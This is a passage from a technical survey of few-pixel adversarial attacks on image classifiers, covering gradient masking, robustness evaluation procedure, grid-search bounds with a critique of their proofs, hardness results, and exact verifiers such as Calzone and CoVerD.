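- **Colours.** On the nine networks trained for L∞ or L2 attacks, the extreme colour indicated by the signs of the gradient was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases, against 12.5% by chance. GRS gives every new pixel this colour.
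- **Pixels to add.** The gradient ranks these poorly, so GRS follows the ranking loosely. It draws a pixel with probability proportional to $e^{z/4}$, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the pixel's predicted benefit exceeds the average. A pixel three standard deviations above average is about twice as likely to enter as an average one.
- **Pixels to drop.** The gradient often ranks these much better, especially on ImageNet. GRS uses $e^{z}$, which makes a pixel that looks three standard deviations cheaper to lose about 20 times as likely to go.
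- **Repeats.** After proposing a pixel, GRS does not propose it again until it has accepted a change, because the gradient stays the same until then.

The acceptance rule mattered most. Making GRS accept every candidate, as sparse-PGD does, raised the share of images it failed to break by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points across five CIFAR-10 tests. Removing any other single component raised that share by 4 points or less.

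### How few pixels suffice

The main comparison covers 13 configurations on CIFAR-10 (12 networks, one at two budgets) and five ImageNet networks at k = 50. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps on images that the researchers had not used to tune GRS. The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent, for some of these configurations. Lower numbers mean stronger attacks. Sparse-AutoAttack is the union of the three attacks to its left.

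| Network | k | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Sparse-AutoAttack and GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 8.7 | 18.6 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L∞ (Wang) | 20 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L2 (Sehwag) | 20 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L2 (Rebuffi) | 20 | 15.4 | 19.5 | 18.2 | 13.7 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
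| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 84.0 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 56.3 |
| ImageNet, standard | 50 | 3.7 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, trained for L∞ (XCiT) | 50 | 30.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 23.4 |

In 17 of the 18 configurations, GRS was at least as strong as the best single member of the ensemble and either beat the whole ensemble or came within one point of it. The exception was the Sehwag network trained for L2, where the ensemble left 4.7% and GRS left 6.4%. GRS beat the ensemble by a statistically significant margin in eight configurations. It needs the equivalent of at most 30,000 evaluations per image, and on CIFAR-10 it ran 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as the ensemble's three members did when run in full.

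The nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist L∞ or L2 attacks keep only about 3% to 12% accuracy under GRS at k = 20 (2% of the pixels). This training still increases the number of pixels an attacker needs. Sparse-AutoAttack reduced a standard network to 20.6% accuracy with three pixels, 5.7% with five and 0.1% with ten. On a network trained for L∞, it left 44.3% with five pixels, 23.6% with ten and 6.3% with 20, so it needed about four times as many pixels to reduce accuracy to around 6%.

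### When the gradient points to the wrong pixels

The sAT and sTRADES networks were trained on images altered by sparse-PGD. Without an attack, sTRADES has an accuracy of 89.8%. At k = 20, sparse-PGD lowers this only to 84.0% or 80.5%, depending on the variant, while Sparse-RS lowers it to 61.4% and GRS to 58.0%. If an image counts as broken when either GRS or the ensemble breaks it, accuracy falls to 56.3%.

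This is gradient masking, in which changes that fool the network exist but its gradients do not lead to them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how well the gradient predicts the benefit of adding a pixel. The rank correlation between the predicted and true benefit was between 0.11 and 0.28 on the nine networks trained for other distances, but −0.17 on sTRADES and −0.24 on sAT. On these two networks, pixels ranked highly by the gradient therefore tended to be worse choices than those ranked low. The ranking of pixels to drop was also reversed. The colour indicated by the gradient's signs was the best of eight in 11% of cases on sTRADES, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance.

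Zhong and Liu attribute masking to the shape of the L0 ball, because selecting the top k pixels can take the search far from the direction of the gradient. This can explain why gradient attacks struggle with few-pixel changes in general, but not why they do so much worse on sAT and sTRADES than on other networks. The training itself is a more likely explanation for that difference. A network trained on the output of sparse-PGD can reduce its loss either by resisting harmful changes or by acquiring gradients that lead sparse-PGD to harmless ones, and training does not distinguish between the two.

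Results for networks trained against the older PGD₀ attack are consistent with this explanation. One of these networks kept 56.0% accuracy at k = 20 under PGD₀, but only 2.4% under sparse-AutoAttack.

Misleading gradients weaken the attack much less when it checks each change before accepting it. On sTRADES, the version of GRS that accepts every candidate left 87.2% of images unbroken, compared with 58.0% for the normal version. Bad proposals slow the normal version down, but they can't make its current state worse. It is still unclear why GRS beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on this network, since using the gradient showed no advantage there in any of the measurements of single changes.

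Even 56.3% overestimates the robustness of sTRADES. When Zhong and Liu confined the changes to two 3 × 3 squares, which the attacks could place anywhere in the image, its accuracy fell to 46.7%. Two such squares contain at most 18 pixels, so all of these altered images lie inside the L0 ball for k = 20, but the attacks that could change any 20 pixels missed many of them.

The discrepancy is much larger for a network trained in the same way on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Sparse-AutoAttack left 61.2% of images correctly classified when it could choose any 200 pixels. With two 10 × 10 squares, which also contain at most 200 pixels, it left 10.0%. The network's true robust accuracy at k = 200 is therefore at most 10.0% on the images tested.

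Masking is probably the cause here too. On sTRADES, projected sparse-PGD left 84.6% of images unbroken with 20 free pixels and 46.9% with the two squares. The network had been trained on scattered pixel changes, and its gradients seem to have remained useful for finding harmful squares.

### Training against few-pixel attacks

Adversarial training generates attacked images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Zhong and Liu trained sAT this way, running sparse-PGD for 20 steps on each batch of images. sTRADES uses the same attack with the TRADES loss, which rewards correct answers on clean images and similar predictions on clean and attacked ones. To make sparse-PGD effective in so few steps, Zhong and Liu set k to 120 during training, six times the value used in testing. They also chose at random between the projected and unprojected variants for each batch.

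Training takes several hours on CIFAR-10 because every update needs a 20-step attack. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried to reduce the attack to a single step. With the sAT method, this left 0.0% accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack at k = 20. One such network correctly classified 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack. It had learned to recognise that attack's changes without becoming robust to others.

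To find out what was wrong with the one-step attack, the researchers scaled its colour changes down in stages. Accuracy never fell below 69%, so the main problem was the attack's poor choice of pixels rather than the strength of its changes. Fixes developed for other distance measures, which adjust the size of the change, did not help.

They also found that the training loss is unusually jagged for few-pixel attacks. A tiny adjustment to the network's weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most damaging one, and the gradient used for training then jumps. They bound the size of the jump by

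$$L_{\theta x}\,\lVert \delta_1 - \delta_2 \rVert + 4L_\theta,$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the worst changes to the image before and after the adjustment, and the constants $L_{\theta x}$ and $L_\theta$ describe how smooth the network is. For few-pixel attacks the distance between $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ can be much larger than for the usual L1, L2 and L∞ budgets.

One remedy is to train on a weighted average of the clean loss and the attacked loss. If the attacked loss has weight α, the bound becomes

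$$\alpha L_{\theta x}\,\lVert \delta_1 - \delta_2 \rVert + 2(1+\alpha)L_\theta.$$

At α = 0.5 this halves the first term and reduces the second by a quarter. Another remedy is soft labels, which give some probability to the incorrect classes. In the experiments, adding soft labels alone to one-step training gave 29.3% accuracy under attack, while adding the averaged loss alone gave 2.6%. The best one-step method combines the TRADES loss, soft labels and random noise added to the training images.

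The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 at k = 20. All figures except the times are accuracies in per cent, and the sparse-PGD column gives the stronger of its two variants.

| Training method | No attack | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT, 20 steps | 84.5 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 | 5 h 16 min |
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 89.8 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 5 h 30 min |
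| sTRADES with soft labels and noise, 20 steps | 82.2 | 72.2 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 5 h 22 min |
| Best one-step method | 82.5 | 67.2 | 65.4 | 63.0 | 50 min |

The one-step method takes less than a sixth of the time and comes within 2.5 points of the best 20-step result. Both methods with soft labels and noise gain accuracy under attack but are more than 7 points less accurate than sTRADES on clean images. The one-step network also shows less sign of masking, since sparse-PGD is only about 2 points weaker than Sparse-RS on it, compared with 20 points on sTRADES.

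These accuracies are only upper limits on robustness. For example, GRS and the two-square attack both reduced the accuracy of sTRADES below the 61.7% in the table. Neither *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* nor the loss-smoothing paper reports the corresponding test for the two newer networks.

### Measuring accuracy under attack

A tester can avoid most of these errors with the following procedure.

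1. **Fix the test.** Choose the network, the images, the range of valid colours and the budget k in whole pixels. Tune the attacks on other images.
2. **Run attacks that work differently.** Include GRS, both variants of sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS. Add attacks confined to small squares that together contain at most k pixels, since these broke many images that the others missed. If gradients are unavailable, Sparse-RS can still run, for free pixels and for squares.
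3. **Restart on the surviving images.** Random starting points matter. In 9 of the 13 CIFAR-10 configurations, two runs of 10,000 steps with a variant of GRS broke more images between them than one run of 23,000 steps.
4. **Increase the number of steps until the accuracy hardly changes.** At 10,000 steps it may still be falling. The same variant of GRS left 58.0% of images unbroken on sTRADES after 10,000 steps and 55.3% after 23,000. A stable result shows only that this attack has little more to find, so it does not replace the other attacks.
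5. **Check every success.** Run the classifier again on the altered image, and confirm that the label is wrong, that at most k pixels differ and that all colours are valid.
6. **Report the union.** Count an image as broken if any attack broke it. On sTRADES, GRS alone left 58.0% of 2,000 images, but the ensemble broke 33 images that GRS had missed, which lowers the figure to 56.3%. Altered images from other methods count as well, such as those found by the grid search that Ruan and colleagues use to bound the safe radius.

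The report should also list the accuracy under each attack separately. If a random search breaks many more images than a gradient attack, the network's gradients are probably masked, and its true robustness may be well below even the accuracy measured against the union of the attacks.

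## Bounding the safe radius by trying pixel sets on a grid

An attack bounds the safe radius only from above. When k is very small, a tester can also try every set of k pixels, with a few values for each pixel. Ruan and colleagues used this idea to build a tool that returns a lower and an upper bound for every image in a test set. They named it L0-TRE in 2018 and DeepTRE in 2019 (TRE stands for "tensor-based robustness evaluation"). The upper bounds are valid because each comes with an altered image that the network labels differently. The lower bounds lack the guarantee that Ruan and colleagues state, for two reasons.

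### How the search works

The search uses the network's confidence values, which are class scores rescaled to be positive and add up to 1. For each image, it starts at k = 1 and proceeds as follows.

1. Take every set of k pixels. For each set, build altered images in which these pixels take every combination of values from a grid, while all other pixels stay as they were. With a grid step of 0.25, each pixel has four values to try.
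2. Run the network on all these images. For each set, record the largest fall in the confidence of the original class and the image that causes it.
3. Find the largest fall over all sets and check the label of that one image. If the label has not changed, raise the lower bound to k. If it has, the safe radius is taken to be k − 1 and the search stops for this image.
4. Combine the recorded changes, most damaging first, until the label changes.
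5. Restore any pixels whose changes turn out to be unnecessary. The number of changed pixels that remain is the upper bound.
6. Increase k by one and repeat.

The fifth step matters because the fourth ranks changes by their individual effects. Suppose that changing pixels a, b and c individually lowers the confidence by 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. Changing a and then b may not alter the label, but changing c as well may. If the label stays wrong when b returns to its original value, changing a and c is enough, and the upper bound is 2 instead of 3.

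A user can stop after any k. The tool estimates an image's safe radius as the midpoint between the two bounds, and "global" robustness as the average of these estimates over the test set.

With n pixels and Δ grid values per pixel, each image needs

$$\binom{n}{k}\,\Delta^k$$

evaluations of the network in round k, plus a few for the upper bound. Ruan and colleagues describe the whole batch as a single query, since a graphics processor can work on many images in parallel. This made the search 38 times as fast on an MNIST network and 93 times as fast on a CIFAR-10 network, but the number of evaluations stays the same. The table gives that number for one greyscale image.

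| k | 14 × 14 pixels, 4 values | 28 × 28 pixels, 4 values | 28 × 28 pixels, all 256 stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 3,136 | 200,704 |
| 2 | 305,760 | 4.9 million | 20 billion |
| 3 | 79 million | 5.1 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |

### What the experiments found

The smaller of the two main test networks, sDNN, reads MNIST digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels and has a test accuracy of 98.7%. Ruan and colleagues ran the search on 5,300 images up to k = 3. The first round took less than 0.1 seconds per image and gave an average estimate of 1.97. The average at the end was 2.1. On one image they picked as a hard case, the first upper bound was 27 pixels, and the second round narrowed the gap between the bounds from 26 pixels to 1.

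These estimates appear to measure the smallest successful change rather than the safe radius, so 2.1 would mean an average safe radius of about 1.1. The values 1.97 and 2.1 are close, which shows that the first round predicts the later ones well. This is weak evidence that either number is right, because both depend on the same grid and label check.

The larger network, DNN-0, classifies full-size digit images with a test accuracy of 99.2%. The search on this network covered 2,400 images and stopped at k = 2, which already takes up to 12 billion evaluations for the whole sample. The bounds were close together for most images.

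Ruan and colleagues also compared seven MNIST designs on 1,000 images each, up to k = 2. The most accurate network, at 99.4%, had a lower robustness estimate than two others that were 97.8% and 98.4% accurate. Adding a convolutional layer to one design made it much less robust, while adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, made another design more robust. They trained only one network per design, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

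The method for computing the upper bound can also be used as an attack. On CIFAR-10, stopping at k = 1 with a grid step of 0.5, it changed an average of 2.62 pixels over 1,000 test images, fewer than any of five other attacks, including the saliency-map attack and Carlini and Wagner's. On MNIST it did about as well as Carlini and Wagner's attack and was 100 times as fast. The other attacks all date from 2018 or earlier, so these comparisons do not show how the method compares with GRS or sparse-PGD.

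Because 2.62 is an average of upper bounds, the average safe radius of these images is at most 1.62 pixels. The paper's formal definition of distance would count colour values instead of pixels here, but the bound still holds.

For ImageNet, Ruan and colleagues give bounds for five networks on a single picture, again stopping at k = 1. AlexNet had an estimate of 2. The search found a successful two-pixel change but no successful one-pixel change, so AlexNet's safe radius would be 1. VGG-16 had the highest estimate, 15. If this is the midpoint between the lower and upper bounds, as their definition implies, the upper bound must have been close to 29, because a search that stops at k = 1 cannot raise the lower bound much above 1.

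They conclude that deeper networks are less robust than shallower ones of similar design, since VGG-19 did worse than VGG-16 and ResNet-101 did worse than ResNet-50. But the lower bounds hardly differ between the networks after one round, so this ranking mostly reflects how many pixels one attack needed to change in one picture.

### A large fall in confidence need not change the label

The lower bound depends on one image, the one with the largest fall in confidence. If that image keeps its label, every other image with k changed pixels is assumed to keep its label too. This assumption can be wrong when there are three or more classes. The example below shows the effect of changing either of two pixels in an image that the network labels A.

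| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Fall in A | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – | 0.30 |
| First pixel changed | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Second pixel changed | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.15 | −0.08 |

Changing the first pixel lowers the confidence in A more, so the search checks the label of that image. The label is still A, so the search raises the lower bound to 1. But changing the second pixel alone changes the label to B, so the true safe radius is 0. Changing the first pixel moves confidence from A to two other classes, but neither ends up above A. Changing the second pixel takes less confidence from A, but B gains all of it and most of C's.

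A simple network, with one linear layer followed by a softmax, can produce exactly these numbers from two black pixels that the attacker turns white.

Ruan and colleagues make the same mistake when they prove the lower bound in the appendix to the 2018 version. They suppose that some image within the lower bound has a different label. They correctly note that confidence falls at least as much for the top-ranked image, but then infer that this image must have a different label too. The second row of the table is a counterexample. In the 2019 version, they describe the same check and refer to the earlier appendix for the proofs.

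With two classes the inference is correct. The two confidences add up to 1, so the label changes exactly when the confidence in the original class drops below 0.5. If any image on the grid changes the label, the one with the lowest confidence does. With more classes, the inference is correct if the search uses the margin instead of the confidence. The smallest margin in the table is −0.08, for the second pixel, so the search would find the error. Using the margin needs no further evaluations, because the network has already computed all class scores for every image on the grid.

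Some of the original lower bounds still hold despite this objection. Suppose there are ten classes and c is the lowest confidence in the original class that the search found. If c is above 0.5, no other class can have a higher confidence than the original one in any image on the grid. If c is below 0.1, the other nine classes share more than 0.9, so at least one of them has a higher confidence than the original class and the check detects the change of label. The check can therefore miss a change of label only when c is between 0.1 and 0.5. Anyone who still has the recorded confidences could count the images in that range.

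### Colours between the grid values

Even a correct check covers only the values on the grid. An attacker can set a pixel to any value between 0 and 1, and the step in the main MNIST experiments was 0.25. A network could be robust at 0.25 and 0.5 and fail in between. Suppose the margin, as one pixel varies, is 0.2 everywhere except for a narrow V-shaped dip that reaches −0.2 at a pixel value of 0.375. If the sides of the dip have slope 4, it extends only from 0.275 to 0.475, so the search would record a margin of 0.2 at every grid value.

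Ruan and colleagues do address this gap in a theorem. For a network with Lipschitz constant K, the minimum found on the grid differs from the true minimum by at most K times half a grid step, measured in a suitable norm. Applied to the margin, with K as the largest change in the margin per unit of change in one pixel, this gives

$$\text{true minimum} \;\ge\; \text{grid minimum} - \frac{k\,K\,\varepsilon}{2},$$

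where ε is the grid step. A certificate therefore requires a grid minimum above kKε/2. In the example with the dip, K is 4 and the error term is 0.5, so a grid minimum of 0.2 proves nothing.

The lower-bound algorithm never subtracts this term. The theorem guarantees that no change to the given number of pixels alters the label, but it treats the grid minimum as the true minimum.

Subtracting the error term would make certificates much harder to obtain. The margin between two confidences is at most 1, and with a step of 0.25 and k = 2 the error term is K/4, so no image could receive a certificate if K were 4 or more. A finer grid reduces the error but requires more evaluations. If K is 4 and the grid minimum is 0.3, the step must be below 0.075. For an MNIST image at k = 2, that means at least 14 values per pixel and 60 million evaluations, compared with 4.9 million at a step of 0.25.

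A tester does not need the Lipschitz constant if the attacker can only supply ordinary image files. These usually store 256 levels per greyscale pixel, so trying all 256 leaves no possible value untested. At k = 1, this takes about 200,000 evaluations for an MNIST image, which is a small computation, and it proves robustness to every one-pixel change that a file can represent. The method scales poorly to more pixels or to colour images. Two greyscale pixels take 20 billion evaluations, and a single pixel of a CIFAR-10 image takes 17 billion because it has almost 17 million possible colours.

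### Whether the two bounds must meet

Ruan and colleagues also state that the upper bounds never rise as k increases and that the upper and lower bounds eventually meet at the true value. Their argument that the upper bounds never rise assumes that if one set of pixels lowers the confidence more than another, it also needs fewer changes to alter the label. This does not follow, but the error is harmless in practice because the tool can keep the best attack found so far.

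Their argument for the second claim lets the lower bound grow until it equals the number of pixels in the image. That can happen only if no change of any size alters the label. A version of the second claim does hold for a corrected search that checks the margin of every image on the grid. Once k is large enough for some image on the grid to have a different label, the search finds that image and settles both bounds, but only for an attacker limited to the grid's colours. An attacker with more colours may need fewer pixels.

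### Why computing the safe radius is hard

The number of pixel sets grows quickly, so an algorithm that avoids trying them all would be useful. But computing the safe radius is NP-hard for ReLU networks, whose neurons output either zero or a positive weighted sum, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every such network unless P = NP. Ruan and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard, but their appendix proves only that a grid search over n pixels takes about (1 + 1/ε)ⁿ evaluations in the worst case. This doesn't rule out a faster algorithm. Sorting a list by trying every possible order is also very slow, for example, but there are fast ways to sort. Their argument that L0 is harder than L1 or L2 has the same flaw, because it compares only the running times of grid searches.

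*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that computing the safe radius is hard, because a fast algorithm for it could also be used to solve the vertex cover problem quickly. A vertex cover of a network of points and lines is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard.

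A simplified version of their construction goes as follows. Give each point a pixel, and start from an all-black image, so that every pixel value is 0. For each line between points u and v, add a neuron that computes

$$\max(0,\; 1 - x_u - x_v).$$

Each line's neuron outputs 1 if the pixels at both ends are black and 0 if either is white. The classifier adds up these outputs and labels the image "covered" if the total is below ½ and "uncovered" otherwise. Turning every pixel in a vertex cover white changes the label to "covered". If the attacker's pixels do not form a vertex cover, some line still has two black ends, so its neuron outputs 1 and the label stays "uncovered". The smallest successful attack therefore changes as many pixels as the smallest vertex cover has points.

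For a triangle, the smallest cover has two points. Turning one pixel white leaves the opposite line uncovered, and turning two white covers all three lines, so the safe radius is 1. Grey values don't help the attacker, because the attacker hasn't changed either pixel of an uncovered line.

Barceló and colleagues prove that, for pixels that are either 0 or 1, deciding whether k pixel changes can alter a ReLU network's label is NP-complete. The question is easy for simpler models. For a linear classifier, we can rank the pixels by how much changing each would lower the original class's score, then change the top k. For a decision tree, a single pass from the leaves to the root gives the answer.

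Even an approximate answer is hard to guarantee. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) derives such a result for adversarial changes from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain all of n elements. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a factor of about ln n of the smallest. The construction above extends this limit to few-pixel attacks if each pixel stands for a set and each neuron for an element. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee finding an attack within that factor of the smallest one for every network.

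These results leave open whether the problem becomes manageable when k is small. Vertex cover does, because an algorithm solves it in time 2ᵏ times the size of the input. Barceló and colleagues prove that for networks with six or more layers, the few-pixel question is hard for a class of problems closely related to those believed to have no such algorithm. This suggests that methods other than trying every set would also slow down rapidly as k grows.

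*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that finding the worst values is NP-hard for ReLU networks even when the attacker may change every input within given limits and so doesn't have to choose which pixels to change. In the formula for how much computation the grid search needs, the first factor comes from the choice of pixels and the second from the choice of values.

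### What a tester can still use

The objections above apply to the algorithm and proofs as published. An implementation that checked the label of every image on the grid would avoid the first objection. In describing their released code, Ruan and colleagues mention no correction and still state that they have shown the problem to be NP-hard.

The upper bounds are valid even if the lower bounds are not, so the altered images that establish them belong in the union of attacks. As an attack, the method needs no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it directly. Its weakness is that it ranks all changes once, by their effect on the original image, and adds them in that order. Unlike a random search, it does not check whether a change still helps after the earlier ones.

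The first round also quickly shows which single pixels matter most to a model, using a few thousand evaluations per greyscale image. Ruan and colleagues use the recorded falls in confidence to map the sensitive areas. The radius estimate from this round can help decide which models deserve closer study, but it should not be reported as a certified radius.

To get a certificate from the search, a tester has to use the margin and either try every storable value or subtract the Lipschitz error. This is practical for greyscale images at k = 1. For larger k, the number of sets becomes the obstacle, since an MNIST image has 80 million sets of three pixels. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen judge it infeasible to verify each set separately for more than two pixels, even with a verifier that handles all values of a set at once. Deng and colleagues' exact verifier covers many sets with each proof and has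 certified MNIST images for up to six pixels.

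## Proving robustness exactly by covering all pixel sets

A 784-pixel MNIST image has about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ sets of six. At a millisecond per set, checking them all would take six months for four pixels and 10,000 years for six. Exact verifiers avoid this by analyzing larger sets of pixels, called blocks. If no change to a block's pixels can alter the label, then no change to any k of them can either, so one proof covers every set of k pixels in the block. For example, a proof for a block of 34 pixels covers 46,376 sets of four.

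Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen introduced this approach in 2023 with a verifier called Calzone. To cover every set of k pixels, Calzone uses a covering design, a collection of equal-sized blocks of pixels in which each such set lies inside at least one block.

The Fano plane is a small example. It arranges seven points on seven lines of three points each, so that any two points share exactly one line. If the points are the pixels of a seven-pixel image, the lines are

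{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

For k = 2 there are 21 pairs of pixels to check. Each line contains three pairs and no pair appears in more than one line, so seven proofs, one per line, cover all 21 pairs.

### Splitting the blocks that fail

Calzone starts from a covering of the whole image and treats each block as follows.

1. Let every pixel in the block take any allowed value, while all other pixels keep their original values. The result is a box, which ordinary verifiers can handle.
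2. Run a fast verifier on the box. Calzone uses GPUPoly, which computes linear bounds on a graphics processor. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the block is safe.
3. If the bound is not positive, cover the block with smaller blocks and check each of those in the same way.
4. If a block of exactly k pixels fails, pass it to an exact solver. The solver either proves the block safe or returns an altered image with a different label.

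The image is robust if every block turns out to be safe, and not robust as soon as the solver finds a counterexample.

Even with exact bounds, a block can fail in step 2 although no attack exists, because every harmful change may involve more than k of its pixels. In the Fano example, the network might misclassify the image when pixels 1, 2 and 3 all change but not when only two of them do. Block {1,2,3} would then fail, but all three of its pairs would pass.

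The procedure is sound because some block contains all the changed pixels of any image in the L0 ball. If verification failed for that block, one of the smaller blocks that replaced it also contains them all. Repeating this step leads to a block that the fast verifier or the solver has proved safe. The procedure is complete because blocks get smaller with every split, so any that keep failing eventually reach size k, where the solver determines whether they are safe. Both properties depend on the solver. The usual choice, the commercial program Gurobi, uses small numerical tolerances, so the results are exact only up to those tolerances.

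### Deciding a single pixel set

The solver works on a mixed-integer program like VHAGaR's, but with only one copy of the network. Suppose earlier bounds show that the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. For the neuron's output y, the program then adds a 0/1 variable a and requires

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1 - a).$$

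These constraints force y to equal z when a = 1 and to equal zero when a = 0. A neuron whose input cannot change sign does not need the variable a. When only k pixels can vary, this is true of many neurons, which keeps the program small.

A tester could instead give the solver the whole L0 ball, with one more 0/1 variable per pixel to record whether that pixel changes. Deng and colleagues tried this for budgets of three to six pixels. The solver alone proved 1,245 of 1,817 cases on fully connected networks, but none of 1,372 on convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. Their verifier, FocusBranch, which uses the solver only as a last resort, proved 1,599 of the fully connected cases and 1,200 of the convolutional ones. It called the solver in 7.4% of the cases it proved. Replacing Gurobi with α,β-CROWN, a specialised neural network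 verifier, made FocusBranch ten times slower in a test on the smallest network at k = 3.

### Choosing the block size

Larger blocks cover more pixel sets, so fewer are needed, but verification fails more often because more pixels can vary. The best size depends on the network and the image. Calzone therefore tests random blocks of different sizes on the given image and records how often the fast verifier succeeds and how long it takes.

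From these samples it plans the splits. In a simple version of the calculation, p(m) is the success rate for blocks of m pixels, c(m) is the time for one check, and R(m, m′) is the number of blocks of size m′ needed to cover one of size m. The expected time to settle a block of m pixels is then

$$T(m) = c(m) + \bigl(1 - p(m)\bigr)\,\min_{k \le m' < m} R(m, m')\,T(m').$$

For blocks of size k, the solver's average time replaces the last part. The calculation starts there and works upwards to find the best way to split a failed block of each size, then the best size for the initial covering. A bad estimate slows verification but can't produce a false certificate, because the verifier still checks every block.

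Calzone could check robustness to changes in up to five pixels. Typical cases took minutes and the hardest took hours, mostly because the number of blocks was still very large.

### Coverings cut from projective geometries

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor, CoVerD, that uses fewer blocks. Its coverings come from finite projective geometries, which generalise the Fano plane. Any two points in such a geometry lie on a line, any three lie in a plane, and so on. The geometry's flats therefore cover all point sets of a given size with very few blocks, but the number of points rarely matches the number of pixels in an image.

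CoVerD takes a geometry with too many points, assigns the pixels to some of them and deletes the rest. For a five-pixel image, deleting points 6 and 7 from the Fano plane leaves

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1}, {2,4}, {2,5}, {3,4}, {3,5}.

All ten pairs of the remaining pixels are still covered, and the block {1} can be removed. The blocks now differ in size, so they no longer form a covering design in the usual sense. Older constructions make the sizes equal by splitting large blocks and padding small ones. CoVerD keeps the unequal blocks and calls the result a covering verification design.

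Comparing many such coverings would take a great deal of time and memory if CoVerD had to build each one. It doesn't have to, because a theorem predicts the sizes. If the geometry has N points and B points per block, and the image has n pixels, the block sizes have mean and variance

$$\mu = \frac{nB}{N}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \mu\left(1 + \frac{(n-1)(B-1)}{N-1} - \mu\right).$$

These values are the same whichever points the pixels occupy, because every point lies in the same number of blocks as any other point, and every pair in the same number as any other pair. In the five-pixel example, the mean is 5 × 3 / 7 = 15/7, and the seven sizes above add up to 15. CoVerD uses the predicted sizes and the sampled success rates to pick the covering with the lowest expected time, then generates that covering's blocks as needed.

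### A run with four pixels

For k = 4, the blocks can be the hyperplanes of a four-dimensional geometry, since any four points lie in a common hyperplane. Each prime power q gives one such geometry, with q⁴ + q³ + q² + q + 1 hyperplanes. After CoVerD deletes the surplus points, the mean block size for an MNIST image is about 784/q.

In one MNIST run, CoVerD had to choose between these two coverings, among others. The standard deviations follow from the formula above.

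| | q = 19 | q = 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of blocks | 137,561 | 292,561 |
| Mean block size | 41 | 34 |
| Standard deviation of block size | 6.2 | 5.7 |

The algorithm chose the covering with more than twice as many blocks because it predicted that the larger blocks would fail too often. The whole run took 659,326 calls to the fast verifier and 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors. If calls take about the same time for both coverings, the one with larger blocks would have been faster only if its 137,561 initial blocks had led to fewer than 521,765 further calls, or about 3.8 per block.

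The run made about 470 calls per second. At that rate, checking all 15.6 billion sets individually would have taken more than a year.

Unequal block sizes are an advantage. A covering with blocks of exactly 34 pixels would need at least 337,000 blocks, since each contains 46,376 sets of four. The geometric covering has the same mean block size but only 292,561 blocks. Its larger blocks more than make up for its smaller ones, because a block of 40 pixels contains 91,390 sets of four, almost twice as many as a block of 34.

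Each additional pixel in the budget makes verification much harder, because the number of blocks is roughly (784/m)ᵏ, where m is the mean block size. With blocks of 34 pixels, a covering of this type for k = 6 has about 155 million blocks. Bringing that back to about 300,000 requires a mean size of 98 pixels, and the fast verifier then has to prove that the network withstands arbitrary changes to an eighth of the image.

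### How far CoVerD gets

Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues found CoVerD on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at k = 4 and 5.1 times as fast at k = 5. It also proved some images robust at k = 6. On the hardest tests, it finished 73% of cases within the five-hour limit per image. These tests used only ten images per network, which is too few to give a useful estimate of certified accuracy.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen later reran CoVerD on its hardest tests, also with eight processors and a five-hour limit, and listed the time for each image. On a fully connected MNIST network at k = 4, proofs took from about 20 minutes to four hours, depending on the image. On a small CIFAR-10 network at k = 3, they took from about 40 minutes to almost four hours.

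In one run on a convolutional MNIST network at k = 6, CoVerD proved three of nine correctly classified images robust, found successful attacks on three and ran out of time on three. It found each attack within four minutes. With a tighter bound that counts only the k most damaging pixels in a block, it also proved the three unresolved images robust. Across the hardest tests, this bound made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast.

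### Fixing some pixels and leaving the rest free

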